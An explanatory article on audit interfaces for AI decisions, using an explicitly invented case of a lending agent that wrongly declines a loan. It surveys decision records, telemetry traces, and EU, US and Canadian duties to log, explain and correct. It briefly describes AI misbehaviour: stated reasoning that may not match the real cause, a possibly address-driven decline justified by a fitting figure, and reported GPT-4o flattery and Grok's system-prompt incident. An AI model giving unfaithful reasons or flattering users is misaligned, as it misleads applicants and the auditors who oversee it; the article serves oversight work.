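# Interfaces for auditing AI decisions: records, stated reasoning, metrics and corrections

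## What an audit interface does and who uses it

An audit interface is a set of software calls that let people examine and challenge an AI system's decisions. One call returns the record of a single decision and any reasoning the system stated for it. Other calls return figures on the system's performance across many decisions, or submit a correction when someone finds a mistake. People need such an interface wherever software screens job applicants, blocks card payments, trades shares or approves loans, because those who must answer for a decision did not make it and mostly were not watching when the system did.

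Some vendors already sell versions of this. Salesforce's *Decision Explainer APIs* let an application store logs of past events and retrieve them later for a report. The company calls the product an "audit-like service". *Transparency in serving. Explanation API*, documentation from the business-software vendor Bizzi, describes a call that takes a transaction number and returns the model version in force at the time, the input without personal details, the output, a confidence figure for each field, the reasoning trace and any human approver. Bizzi also logs every use of the call. Because these are vendors' accounts of their own products, they are good evidence of what companies offer but not of how well it works.

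### An invented loan decision

The following case is invented. Larkfield Credit, a consumer lender in Dublin, uses an AI agent to handle personal loan applications. On 12 March 2026 Nora Byrne applies for €9,000. The agent reads her form and two pay slips, requests a credit report, and sends some figures to a separate scoring model, which estimates her chance of default at 17%. Larkfield's cut-off is 20%, so she passes. The agent then applies a second rule, that monthly debt payments may not exceed 40% of monthly income. With the new loan, Byrne's payments would come to €1,290 a month. The agent puts her monthly income at €3,000, which gives 43%. It declines the application, and no employee looks at the file.

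In September Byrne asks why. She has two jobs and sent a pay slip from each. The second job pays €400 a month, which brings her income to €3,400 and the ratio to just under 38%.

Several programs handled that file and exchanged data through application programming interfaces (APIs). An API is an agreed set of requests that one program will accept from another. An API call is one such request, and the other program sends a reply. As the programs run, they also write a log, which is a list of time-stamped entries such as "credit report requested, 10:02:14".

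The agent is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text piece by piece. It is an agent under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) because it uses tools and acts on its environment in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human oversight. Larkfield's agent uses a reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. The scoring model is much simpler. It takes a fixed list of numbers, such as income and missed payments, and returns a single number without writing any reasoning.

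A model's internal activity, as distinct from the text it writes, consists of the vast arrays of numbers it computes to turn its input into each word of its output, using its weights, the values set in training. Nobody can read these numbers as prose, though interpretability researchers try to decode them. A model can do useful computation internally without writing it out. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested models on counting items in a string, and one leading model stopped its written tally at 93 but then gave the correct total, 198.

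### Reading, measuring and correcting

Suppose a complaints officer at Larkfield starts looking into Byrne's question. In the sketches below, GET requests data, POST submits it, and the braces contain what the programs send.

```
GET /decisions/48213?include=reasoning

{ "decision": "declined",
  "time": "2026-03-12T10:02:31Z",
  "agent_version": "4.2",
  "policy_version": "2026-01",
  "inputs": ["form", "pay_slip_1", "pay_slip_2", "credit_report"],
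  "steps": [
    {"tool": "score_model", "result": 0.17, "cutoff": 0.20},
    {"tool": "debt_ratio", "debt": 1290, "income": 3000,
     "result": 0.43, "limit": 0.40} ],
  "reasoning": "Income is €3,000 a month. Debt payments take 43%
     of it, above the 40% limit. Decline.",
  "reasoning_type": "summary",
  "human_review": null }
```

Ordinary software wrote most of this reply, recording each event as it happened. The reasoning field instead holds a model's own account of its reasoning, which here is only a summary because some providers withhold the full text.

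A reviewer needs the version numbers and the cut-off to make sense of a past decision. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a simpler system, a classifier that answers yes, no or "to be decided". Its record for each prediction holds an identifier for the input, the model version, the probabilities, the threshold in use and the final label. An operator can move the threshold without retraining the model, so the same score can produce different outcomes at different times. Byrne's 17% was a pass in March. If Larkfield tightened its cut-off to 15% over the summer, an officer who looked only at the score and the current policy would wrongly conclude that she had failed.

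The officer may also want to know whether Byrne's case is a one-off.

```
GET /metrics?product=personal_loan&from=2026-01-01&to=2026-03-31

{ "decisions": 12400,
  "declined": 3472,
  "decline_rate": 0.28,
  "declines_reviewed_by_staff": 310,
  "declines_overridden": 62 }
```

An override occurs when a human replaces one of the agent's decisions with another. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from a finance-industry foundation for open-source software, recommends that firms also track other figures, including error rates, customer complaints, how decisions turned out, and differences in outcome between customer groups. These figures could show that declines have risen among applicants with two employers, which no single file would reveal, but they would not show what went wrong in Byrne's file.

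Having found the second pay slip, the officer submits a correction.

```
POST /decisions/48213/corrections

{ "field": "monthly_income",
  "recorded": 3000,
  "proposed": 3400,
  "evidence": "pay_slip_2",
  "submitted_by": "complaints_officer_07" }

reply:
{ "correction_id": "C-911",
  "status": "awaiting_review",
  "decision": "declined" }
```

According to the last line of the reply, Larkfield has received the correction, but Byrne's application is still declined. A correction can target a piece of data, the decision itself or the system's future behaviour, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the others. Larkfield could change her income to €3,400 without approving the loan, and it could approve the loan without stopping the agent from leaving out the next applicant's second job.

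### Who asks, and what they want to know

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) sorts the people who need explanations of AI systems into developers, validators (such as auditors and compliance officers), operators who use the outputs to make decisions, and the subjects of those decisions. For an audit interface, it helps to separate internal validators from external ones, because an auditor employed by Larkfield is in a different position from an outside auditor.

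| User | Question about the loan case | What they mainly need |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (Larkfield's lending team) | Is the agent working properly, and should staff step in on this file? | Current metrics, readable reasons, a way to override |
| Internal auditor | Did the agent apply the policy in force on 12 March, and how many other files share the fault? | Complete decision records that can be searched |
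| Outside auditor | Can these facts be established without taking Larkfield's word for them? | Records, and some means of checking them independently |
| Regulator | Does Larkfield treat applicants lawfully, and can it prove it? | Metrics by group, plus individual records on demand |
| Applicant (Byrne) | Why did you turn me down, and what can I do about it? | A plain explanation and a route for correction |

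*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) has a similar list. In it, auditors and regulators ask whether they can reconstruct what a system did "without privileged vendor access". The paper singles out individual users as the group that usually has no audit staff to ask questions for it.

These needs conflict even in a system with no language model. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud filter for payments that combines 250 decision trees over 87 features of each transaction. It handles about 4.2 million transactions a day, of which about 0.08% are fraudulent, and it has 200 milliseconds to score each one and explain the score. Regulators and compliance officers want logs that reveal tampering and let them reconstruct any blocking decision long afterwards, but a full log would slow down the analysts who can lift a block. Those analysts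 want to see at once which features triggered the alert, so that they override the right blocks, and a short list of features would not satisfy a regulator.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information that is enough to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision. The figure "income: €3,000" is enough for Byrne to trigger a review, because she knows it is wrong. To get the decline reversed, she also needs the 40% rule, the debt figure and proof that the second pay slip reached the lender. If a loan officer had made the final decision on the agent's advice, she would also need to know how the officer used that advice.

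Larkfield writes the explanation the applicant receives, and it may prefer that she not contest the decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of submissions on how people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions, notes that a decision maker could in theory shape an explanation so that fewer people contest. That is one reason to let an auditor see more than the applicant's letter, whatever the law requires the lender to include in it.

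### What happened, why, and whether it was justified

Byrne's "why?" contains three questions: what the system did, what caused it to do that, and whether the decision was right. People who build or buy audit interfaces often treat them as one.

An auditor can work out what happened from a log alone if the log is complete and unaltered. For moderate-stakes uses, FINOS's guidance describes logging data sources, times, tool calls and outcomes, which is enough to reconstruct "what happened" but not "why it happened". For Byrne's file, such a log would show that the agent received both pay slips, passed an income of €3,000 to the ratio calculation, got 43% and declined, with no human involved.

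Thin logs don't provide even that. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) lists six questions an auditor might ask: whether the system admitted a request, which option it chose, what else it considered, why it rejected each alternative, whether an acceptable alternative existed, and whether someone can re-derive the decision from the record. Chernov compared a detailed decision record with the ordinary log of a program that admits or refuses software on a computing cluster. The detailed record was enough to answer all six questions, but the ordinary log was enough for only two: whether the request was admitted and why a rejected one failed. The test was small, and the prototype was Chernov's own. The test also concerned a system that applies written rules, where a log can establish the cause of a decision because the cause is the rule that fired.

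Language models remove that convenience. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, points out that older oversight assumed someone had written down the logic behind a decision and an inspector could read it. Nobody wrote a rule telling Larkfield's agent to count one job and ignore the other. The log is compatible with several explanations. The agent may have overlooked the second pay slip or dismissed the job as casual work. It may also have leaned towards a decline because of Byrne's address and chosen the income figure that fitted.

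Auditors can read an agent's stated reasoning, but it may differ from the real cause of the decision. An explanation that a model writes after the decision comes from a separate computation, and Eftekharizadeh argues in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) that nothing guarantees this computation involves whatever drove the answer. A chain of thought written before the decision can also leave out part of the work. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) cite developers' own reports that recent models can do more without writing it down.

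Stated reasoning is still useful because an auditor can compare it with the file. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) does this for a system that screens job applicants, checking whether the model's assessments agree with the résumé. In Byrne's case that comparison exposes the error in minutes. But agreement with the file would not have shown that the stated reason was the one that produced the decision, a limit that *Can AI Judge You?* acknowledges in its own audit. Ren and colleagues call an agent's reasoning "a claim to test, not a record". Yet in the studies they reviewed, researchers recorded reasoning more often than any other item, and least often recorded a rerun of the decision on identical inputs, which would help to test the claim.

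Whether the decision was justified is a separate question, which the word "why" can obscure. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, follows legal writers in using "how" for the way a decision came about and "why" for the reasons that make it acceptable, but an engineer who asks "why" when tracing a fault usually wants the cause. To judge whether a decision was justified, a reviewer needs the true facts about the applicant and a standard from outside the log, such as the lending policy or the law. The decline was wrong by Larkfield's own rule, because the ratio was under 38%. Byrne might also object to the rule itself, because she has carried the same debts for years without missing a payment. *Conceptualising Contestability* warns that the person who makes a decision and the person who lives with it may disagree about what would justify it.

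Naming a rule does not show that it fits the case. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed in a European Union database after restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading the count was 24. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the results.

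What caused a decision and whether it was justified are separate questions. If Byrne's income had really been €3,000, the decline would have complied with the policy even if the agent had declined her because of her address. An agent can also report its own miscount accurately, and the decision is still wrong. The complaints officer can therefore correct Byrne's case without learning why the agent ignored her second job, because the pay slip is among the inputs and the officer can add the missing income to the €3,000. The cause matters more to the internal auditor, who has to estimate how many of the other 3,471 declines that quarter involved the same error.

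## What the law requires to be recorded, explained and correctable

Lenders and their suppliers have separate legal duties to keep records, explain decisions and correct mistakes. An audit interface is one way to meet these duties, but no European, American or Canadian law discussed here requires Larkfield to build one. Because Larkfield lends in Dublin, most of its duties come from European Union law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include those used to assess individuals' creditworthiness.

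The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If Larkfield built its agent on a language model rented from another company, Larkfield is both provider and deployer, and the other company is its supplier.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. A system already in service by then stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. Larkfield's agent was running in March 2026, so it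 could stay outside them for years. The regulation does not specify whether a new version of the rented language model would count as a significant change.

Member states had to start applying Directive (EU) 2023/2225, the new Consumer Credit Directive, earlier than that, on 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023).

| Text | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
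|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15, 16 and 22 | Explain automated decisions, correct data, let people contest | Applies since May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 17 and 20 | Give reasons for restricting content, hear complaints | Applies in full since February 2024 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Keep credit information, explain and review assessments | Due to apply through national law since 20 November 2026 |
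| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Keep logs, allow human override | Applies to credit systems from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain decisions that rely on high-risk AI | Start date passed on 2 August 2026, but effect uncertain |
| US Regulation B | Give specific reasons for refusing credit | In force |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Manage the risks of models | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 |

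It is unclear whether Article 86 has any effect before December 2027. The amended Article 113 postpones only three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until that rule applies, so Article 86 covers none before then.

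Of the European texts in the table that cover lending, only the GDPR already applied when Larkfield turned Byrne down in March. An applicant whom Larkfield turned down today could also rely on whatever Irish law implements the Consumer Credit Directive.

### Recording

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes, monitor the system once it is on the market, and supervise it in use. These purposes all concern the system as a whole and do not include reconstructing one applicant's case, although logs good enough to trace faults will often allow it.

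Article 12 lists compulsory log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Article 12 prescribes no fields for a lending agent, and Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that it prescribes no format either.

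Larkfield's engineers would therefore have to work out for themselves what to log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual list of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The text of Article 12 doesn't settle whether the usual list is enough. It would be enough in Byrne's case, since no employee was involved. But if a loan officer had signed off the refusal, those records would not show whether the officer had opened the second pay slip.

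Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. For Byrne's refusal, six months ended on 12 September 2026, so a lender that kept only the minimum could have deleted her log before she asked about it. Financial institutions under EU rules on internal governance must instead keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires, so the period depends on that law. The Consumer Credit Directive also requires lenders to keep the income and expense information behind each assessment, but its Article 18 doesn't specify how long.

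In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The records must include the application, the information used to evaluate it and the reasons the lender gave.

Canada's Guideline E-23 concerns records of models more than records of decisions. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, issued it in September 2025. The guideline asks those institutions to keep an inventory of their models, including AI models and models from vendors, and to document, test and monitor each one in proportion to its risk. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that the institutions had less than a year to prepare. The supervisor reads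 these records, but the guideline gives an applicant like Byrne no right to see them.

### Explaining

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much a company had to disclose. The leading case on this question arose from a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

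An Austrian operator refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, had run an automated check and rated her credit as too weak. When CK asked how it had reached that rating, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting, and it claimed trade secrecy for the rest. In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. The company told her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act.

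CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which saw signs that the information the company had given her was also untrue. It showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite. The court's expert proposed that the company give her the data it had used, the formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her check the answer, the company would also list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

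The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The judges held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. A company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company cannot use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse. The judges did not adopt the expert's list, but suggested that for a credit profile it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

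Larkfield could do that in one sentence, by telling Byrne that with debt payments of €1,290 a month, she would have passed on a monthly income of €3,225. She earns €3,400, so she would see at once that something was wrong. A printout of everything the agent did would contain the same error, but she would have to search for it.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR might not help if a loan officer had made the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act would help once it takes effect, because it covers decisions a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and the Consumer Credit Directive now provides one for any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme,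 argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer group BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, a lender must state the specific principal reasons and may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's sample form includes the phrase "excessive obligations in relation to income", which would fit Byrne's refusal. The lender need not explain how or why that factor counted against her. She would learn that her debt ratio was the problem but not that Larkfield had put her income at €3,000, so she might never suspect a mistake.

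### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet Austria had relied on an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see.

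EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. Larkfield might claim that its 40% limit qualifies, since applicants who knew it could adjust their figures to pass. The one-sentence explanation reveals the limit, because €1,290 divided by €3,225 is 40%. To withhold the limit, Larkfield would have to submit its claim to the Irish Data Protection Commission or a court, which might allow a vaguer explanation.

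The ruling therefore lets an authority see more than the applicant does. The applicant also has to rely on that authority, because CK did not win a general right to the formula or to other people's scores, which she could have used to check the company's account herself.

### Correcting

Byrne's income figure is the easiest thing to correct. Under GDPR Article 16, a company must correct inaccurate personal data without undue delay when the person asks, and it normally has a month to respond. That duty covers the figure but does not require the company to reconsider the loan decision.

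The applicant needs Article 22 to reopen the decision. A lender may make a fully automated decision if a contract requires it or the applicant has consented, but it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make clear that lenders may use the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. Article 22 sets no standard for the human review. It does not specify what the reviewer must read, or require them to reverse a refusal that relied on a wrong figure.

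The Consumer Credit Directive goes further by letting applicants request a review of both the credit assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application it processed automatically must tell the applicant how to contest the decision. The lender must also base its assessment on accurate income information and verify it appropriately. An applicant in Byrne's position today could argue that leaving out a pay slip broke that rule, whatever the agent's reason.

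Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the staff supervising them can disregard, override or reverse an output. Larkfield's officers must therefore be able to override the system, but Byrne has no right under Article 14 to make them do so. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends that they record who the reviewer is, what that person may decide and what triggers an intervention.

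The Digital Services Act has the most detailed complaints procedure of these laws, although it covers online services and not lenders. Under Article 17, a service that removes a post or suspends an account must state the facts it relied on, any use of automated tools, and why the content broke the law or the service's terms. The statements Brandes examined show how easily a form can appear to satisfy that duty without doing so. Article 20 requires larger platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. They must reverse a decision without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and they may not decide complaints by software alone.

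In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers dispute errors in a credit report. This would not help Byrne if she lived there, because her credit report was correct and the lender had misread her pay slips. Regulation B would not give her a right to have the decision reviewed either.

All these rights depend on an individual complaining. The agent may also have ignored other applicants' second jobs, and the GDPR's general principle of accuracy is more useful for them because it requires a company to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data even if nobody has asked. Once Larkfield has found the error in Byrne's file, it would struggle to justify not checking other files for the same error.

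### Whether the reasons must be true

Article 86 calls for "clear and meaningful" explanations, and the Consumer Credit Directive for "clear and comprehensible" ones. Those words mostly concern how an explanation reads. The Court of Justice and the American rules more explicitly require explanations to be true. The Court requires an account of the procedure actually applied, and the official commentary on Regulation B requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, so a convincing but false reason fails both tests. The commentary also requires lenders to disclose a principal reason even if the applicant would not see its relevance.

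Neither the Court nor the commentary explains how to check a language model's reasons. The Court was dealing with a score, and when a formula produces a score, the formula is both the procedure and the cause of the result. For Larkfield's agent, the procedure and the cause may differ. A court might accept the debt-ratio calculation in the log as the procedure actually applied, although the log does not show why the agent used €3,000. If Byrne's address had led the agent to ignore her second job, a letter citing the debt ratio would describe the calculation correctly but omit the effect of her address. That would arguably break the American rule on principal reasons, but nobody could prove it from the letter or the log.

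The judges in CK had reason to doubt the explanation because it contradicted the outcome, but the agent's explanation matches its outcome exactly, whether or not it is faithful. The law can therefore require faithful reasons, at least in some cases, without giving an auditor a way to recognise them.

### When the party that must explain lacks the evidence

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), Jankov and Piernot argue that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. An AI decision comes from a chain of models, data sources, software and business rules, and a different company may control each part. Many firms log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. If the supplier has since replaced the model, it can be impossible to establish which configuration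 produced the result.

Larkfield's officers, for example, can see most of what they need in its record, but the supplier holds the raw trace, which is the chain of thought exactly as the model wrote it.

| Item | Does a law require it? | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Income figure and pay slips | Yes, under the Consumer Credit Directive | Larkfield |
| The 40% rule | Yes, as part of the lender's documented procedures | Larkfield |
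| Times and tool calls | Only in general terms, under AI Act Article 12 | Larkfield |
| Version of the agent | Not by name, though tracing a fault usually needs it | Larkfield |
| Exact version of the language model | Not by name | Supplier, unless it tells Larkfield |
| Raw trace | Not by name | Supplier |

One reply is that the deployer caused much of the gap. The prompt, the documents and the thresholds pass through Larkfield's software, so Larkfield can record them without anyone's permission. Better logging alone would have resolved Byrne's complaint. But it would not prove to an outsider that the log is genuine, and Futurium's *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* argues that a record is useful to outsiders only if they can trust it without trusting the operator.

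Data protection law also places some duties on the companies that hold the evidence. Dun & Bradstreet Austria owed CK the explanation even though the mobile operator had refused the contract. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice had already held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company that sells scores therefore cannot always leave the explanation to its customers. This reasoning probably does not apply to a company that rents out a general-purpose language model, because it makes no credit assessment. If such a company handles Byrne's data only on Larkfield's instructions, under the GDPR their contract must require it to help Larkfield answer her, as far as possible.

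The AI Act offers a more direct remedy from December 2027. Article 25, as amended by the AI Omnibus, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. This is a substantial answer to Jankov and Piernot, but it helps the company that built the system more than one that bought it ready-made, and a small lender may have little say over the terms.

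The article also limits access to what compliance requires. Since Article 12 doesn't mention a model's reasoning, a supplier can argue that the raw trace is unnecessary. If the supplier stores the trace, Byrne may have a claim to parts of it, because text about an identifiable person is usually personal data. The supplier could object that the trace is a trade secret. None of the provisions above clearly forbids the supplier from deleting the trace after a few days. If that happened, Larkfield would still have to give Byrne an account of the procedure actually applied, and would have to write it from a summary.

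## What a decision record contains and how it is kept intact

Nobody at Larkfield watched the agent refuse Nora Byrne's application in March, so six months later the complaints officer can learn only what the software recorded at the time. The decision record has to be detailed enough to answer questions nobody had thought of then, and Larkfield has to be able to show that it has not changed the record since.

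### The loan decision, field by field

A fuller version of Byrne's record might look like this, with some entries left out:

```
{ "decision_id": "48213", "application_id": "A-20931",
  "trace_id": "7c1e...", "record_format": "3",
  "versions": {
    "agent": "4.2", "prompt": "loan-17",
    "policy": "2026-01", "score_model": "9.1",
    "model_requested": "supplier-large",
    "model_that_replied": "supplier-large-2026-02" },
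  "inputs": [
    {"file": "pay_slip_1", "received": "10:01:38Z", "sent_to_model": true},
    {"file": "pay_slip_2", "received": "10:01:40Z", "sent_to_model": true} ],
  "retrieved": [
    {"document": "lending_guide", "edition": "6", "passage": "12"} ],
  "tool_calls": [
    {"tool": "debt_ratio", "arguments": {"debt": 1290, "income": 3000},
     "result": 0.43} ],
  "rules": [
    {"rule": "max_default_risk", "value": 0.17, "limit": 0.20, "passed": true},
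    {"rule": "max_debt_ratio", "value": 0.43, "limit": 0.40, "passed": false} ],
  "rejected": [
    {"option": "approve", "because": "max_debt_ratio"},
    {"option": "refer_to_staff", "because": null} ],
  "output": {"decision": "declined", "letter": "L-48213"},
  "human_actions": [],
  "times": {"decided": "10:02:31Z", "letter_sent": "10:05:00Z"} }
```

Each group of fields answers a question that the others can't.

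| Field | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Which log entries, letters and later corrections belong to this decision? |
| Model and prompt versions | Did a change to the system cause the error? |
| Inputs | Did the second pay slip reach the model? |
| Retrieved documents | Which guidance did the agent have in front of it? |
| Tool calls | Which figures produced the 43%? |
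| Rules and thresholds | What did an applicant have to satisfy that day? |
| Alternatives rejected | Could the agent have passed the file to a person? |
| Output | What did Larkfield decide, and what did it tell Byrne? |
| Human actions | Did anyone check the refusal, and which documents did they open? |
| Times | Did the pay slip arrive before the decision or after it? |

The record needs both a model version and a prompt version because either can change without the other. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a failure of each kind. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The next month, xAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) of its chatbot Grok, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A record with only a model version would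 have shown no change in the Grok case. Larkfield also has to keep the text of every old prompt, because a version number is useless if the company has overwritten the text it refers to.

The retrieved field covers documents the agent looked up itself. If passage 12 of the lending guide tells staff to leave out casual earnings, the agent may have left out Byrne's €400. The officer needs the edition number to check this, because the guide may have changed since March.

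Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent failures into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, prompt and scaffolding (the code that assembles the model's input and passes its requests to tools). Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly with what it had. A single failure can combine causes from different groups.

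Any of the three could have caused the error in Byrne's income. The scaffolding might have cut her file to fit a length limit, so the model never received the second pay slip. The lending guide might have misled the agent. Or the agent might have had both figures and good guidance and still used only one figure. The inputs field rules out the first explanation because it shows what the software sent to the model as well as what Byrne uploaded. Many logs list only the uploaded files, which isn't enough to tell a scaffolding fault from a reading error.

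Even a good record doesn't contain everything an investigator needs. Ezell and colleagues also ask for documentation of the system, access to it, and information about its tools. Larkfield's record shows that the agent called a tool named debt_ratio, but the officer has to look elsewhere to learn whether the tool takes one employer's pay or the applicant's total income.

### How a trace connects the steps

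The facts in Byrne's record come from several programs, each with its own log. A telemetry trace connects these logs in a record of which program did what and when. A telemetry trace differs from the raw trace of a model's chain of thought. It consists of spans, each covering one operation, with a start time and a duration.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to the operations of an agent. As OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains, a span called `invoke_agent` sits at the top, with a `chat` span below it for each call to the language model and an `execute_tool` span for each use of a tool. The conventions also define a `retrieval` span for looking up documents. Byrne's trace might look like this:

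```
invoke_agent loan_agent          10:02:06   25.0 s
  chat                           10:02:06    7.9 s
  execute_tool credit_report     10:02:14    3.0 s
  retrieval lending_guide        10:02:17    0.4 s
  execute_tool score_model       10:02:18    0.2 s
  chat                           10:02:18    5.8 s
  execute_tool debt_ratio        10:02:24    0.1 s
  chat                           10:02:25    6.0 s
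```

The first program to handle the application creates a random trace ID and sends it with every request. Each program that receives a request copies the trace ID into its own log, creates an ID for its own span, and notes which span called it. Software can later collect the spans that share a trace ID and arrange them into a tree. If one program fails to pass the ID on, the trace splits in two, and someone has to match the halves by time. The credit agency is a separate company, so Larkfield's trace probably shows only that the agent sent a request and got a reply three seconds later.

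The default settings would omit the figure that matters most to Byrne. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend that software not record instructions, inputs, outputs, or the arguments and results of tool calls unless someone turns this on. With those settings, Larkfield's trace would show that the agent called debt_ratio at 10:02:24 and that the call took a tenth of a second, but it would not include the €3,000 or the 43%.

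OpenTelemetry's default is sensible because prompts and outputs are bulky and often contain personal data, and engineers who read traces to fix slow software don't need to see an applicant's pay slips. For systems in live use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. This also suits an audit, provided that a reader can use the reference to detect whether someone has since replaced the stored file.

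Monitoring tools often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough to measure average speed, but a lender needs the record of every decision, including Byrne's. The conventions partly address this by recommending that software with an upload function save the content whether or not its trace is sampled.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved them into their own repository in June 2026, still labelled "Development", and had published no official release from it by 21 August. The database company Greptime's blog (2026) reports that version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. An auditor who searched several years of records for only the new name would miss the older ones. Both names may even appear in the same trace, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for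 GenAI agent and framework spans* specify that existing software should keep using the old version by default. Byrne's record therefore includes a record_format field so that a later reader can tell how to interpret the rest.

The conventions have separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that replied. These can differ because suppliers often offer a model under a general name and choose which exact version responds. The second field partly fills the gap in Larkfield's evidence, although Larkfield still has to trust the supplier to report the model correctly. The provider's name is less reliable, because software fills it in from its "best knowledge" and may be wrong when a request passes through an intermediary.

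### A full record against an ordinary log

A trace shows which operations ran, but not which other outcomes the system could have chosen. In the Brain API paper (September 2026), Chernov tested how much including these alternatives improves a record. Chernov proposed a "decision artifact" with seven parts: the goal, the policy versions, the circumstances at the time, the options considered, the plan selected, the options rejected and the reasons, and the ranking that settled the choice.

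Chernov took test cases from a public library of 49 policies for admitting software to computing clusters. Ten of the policies came with one compliant and one non-compliant example, and Chernov gave the prototype both as options for the same task. In these ten cases, the artifact was enough to answer all six audit questions, while an ordinary admission log was enough for only two. Chernov could also re-derive each decision from the artifact alone by finding the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy check and confirming that the system had chosen it.

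Chernov built the prototype, translated the policies into its format and wrote the six questions, so a large advantage for the artifact is unsurprising. An admission controller also receives only one proposal at a time, so its log has no alternatives to list. This accounts for two of the four questions the log failed.

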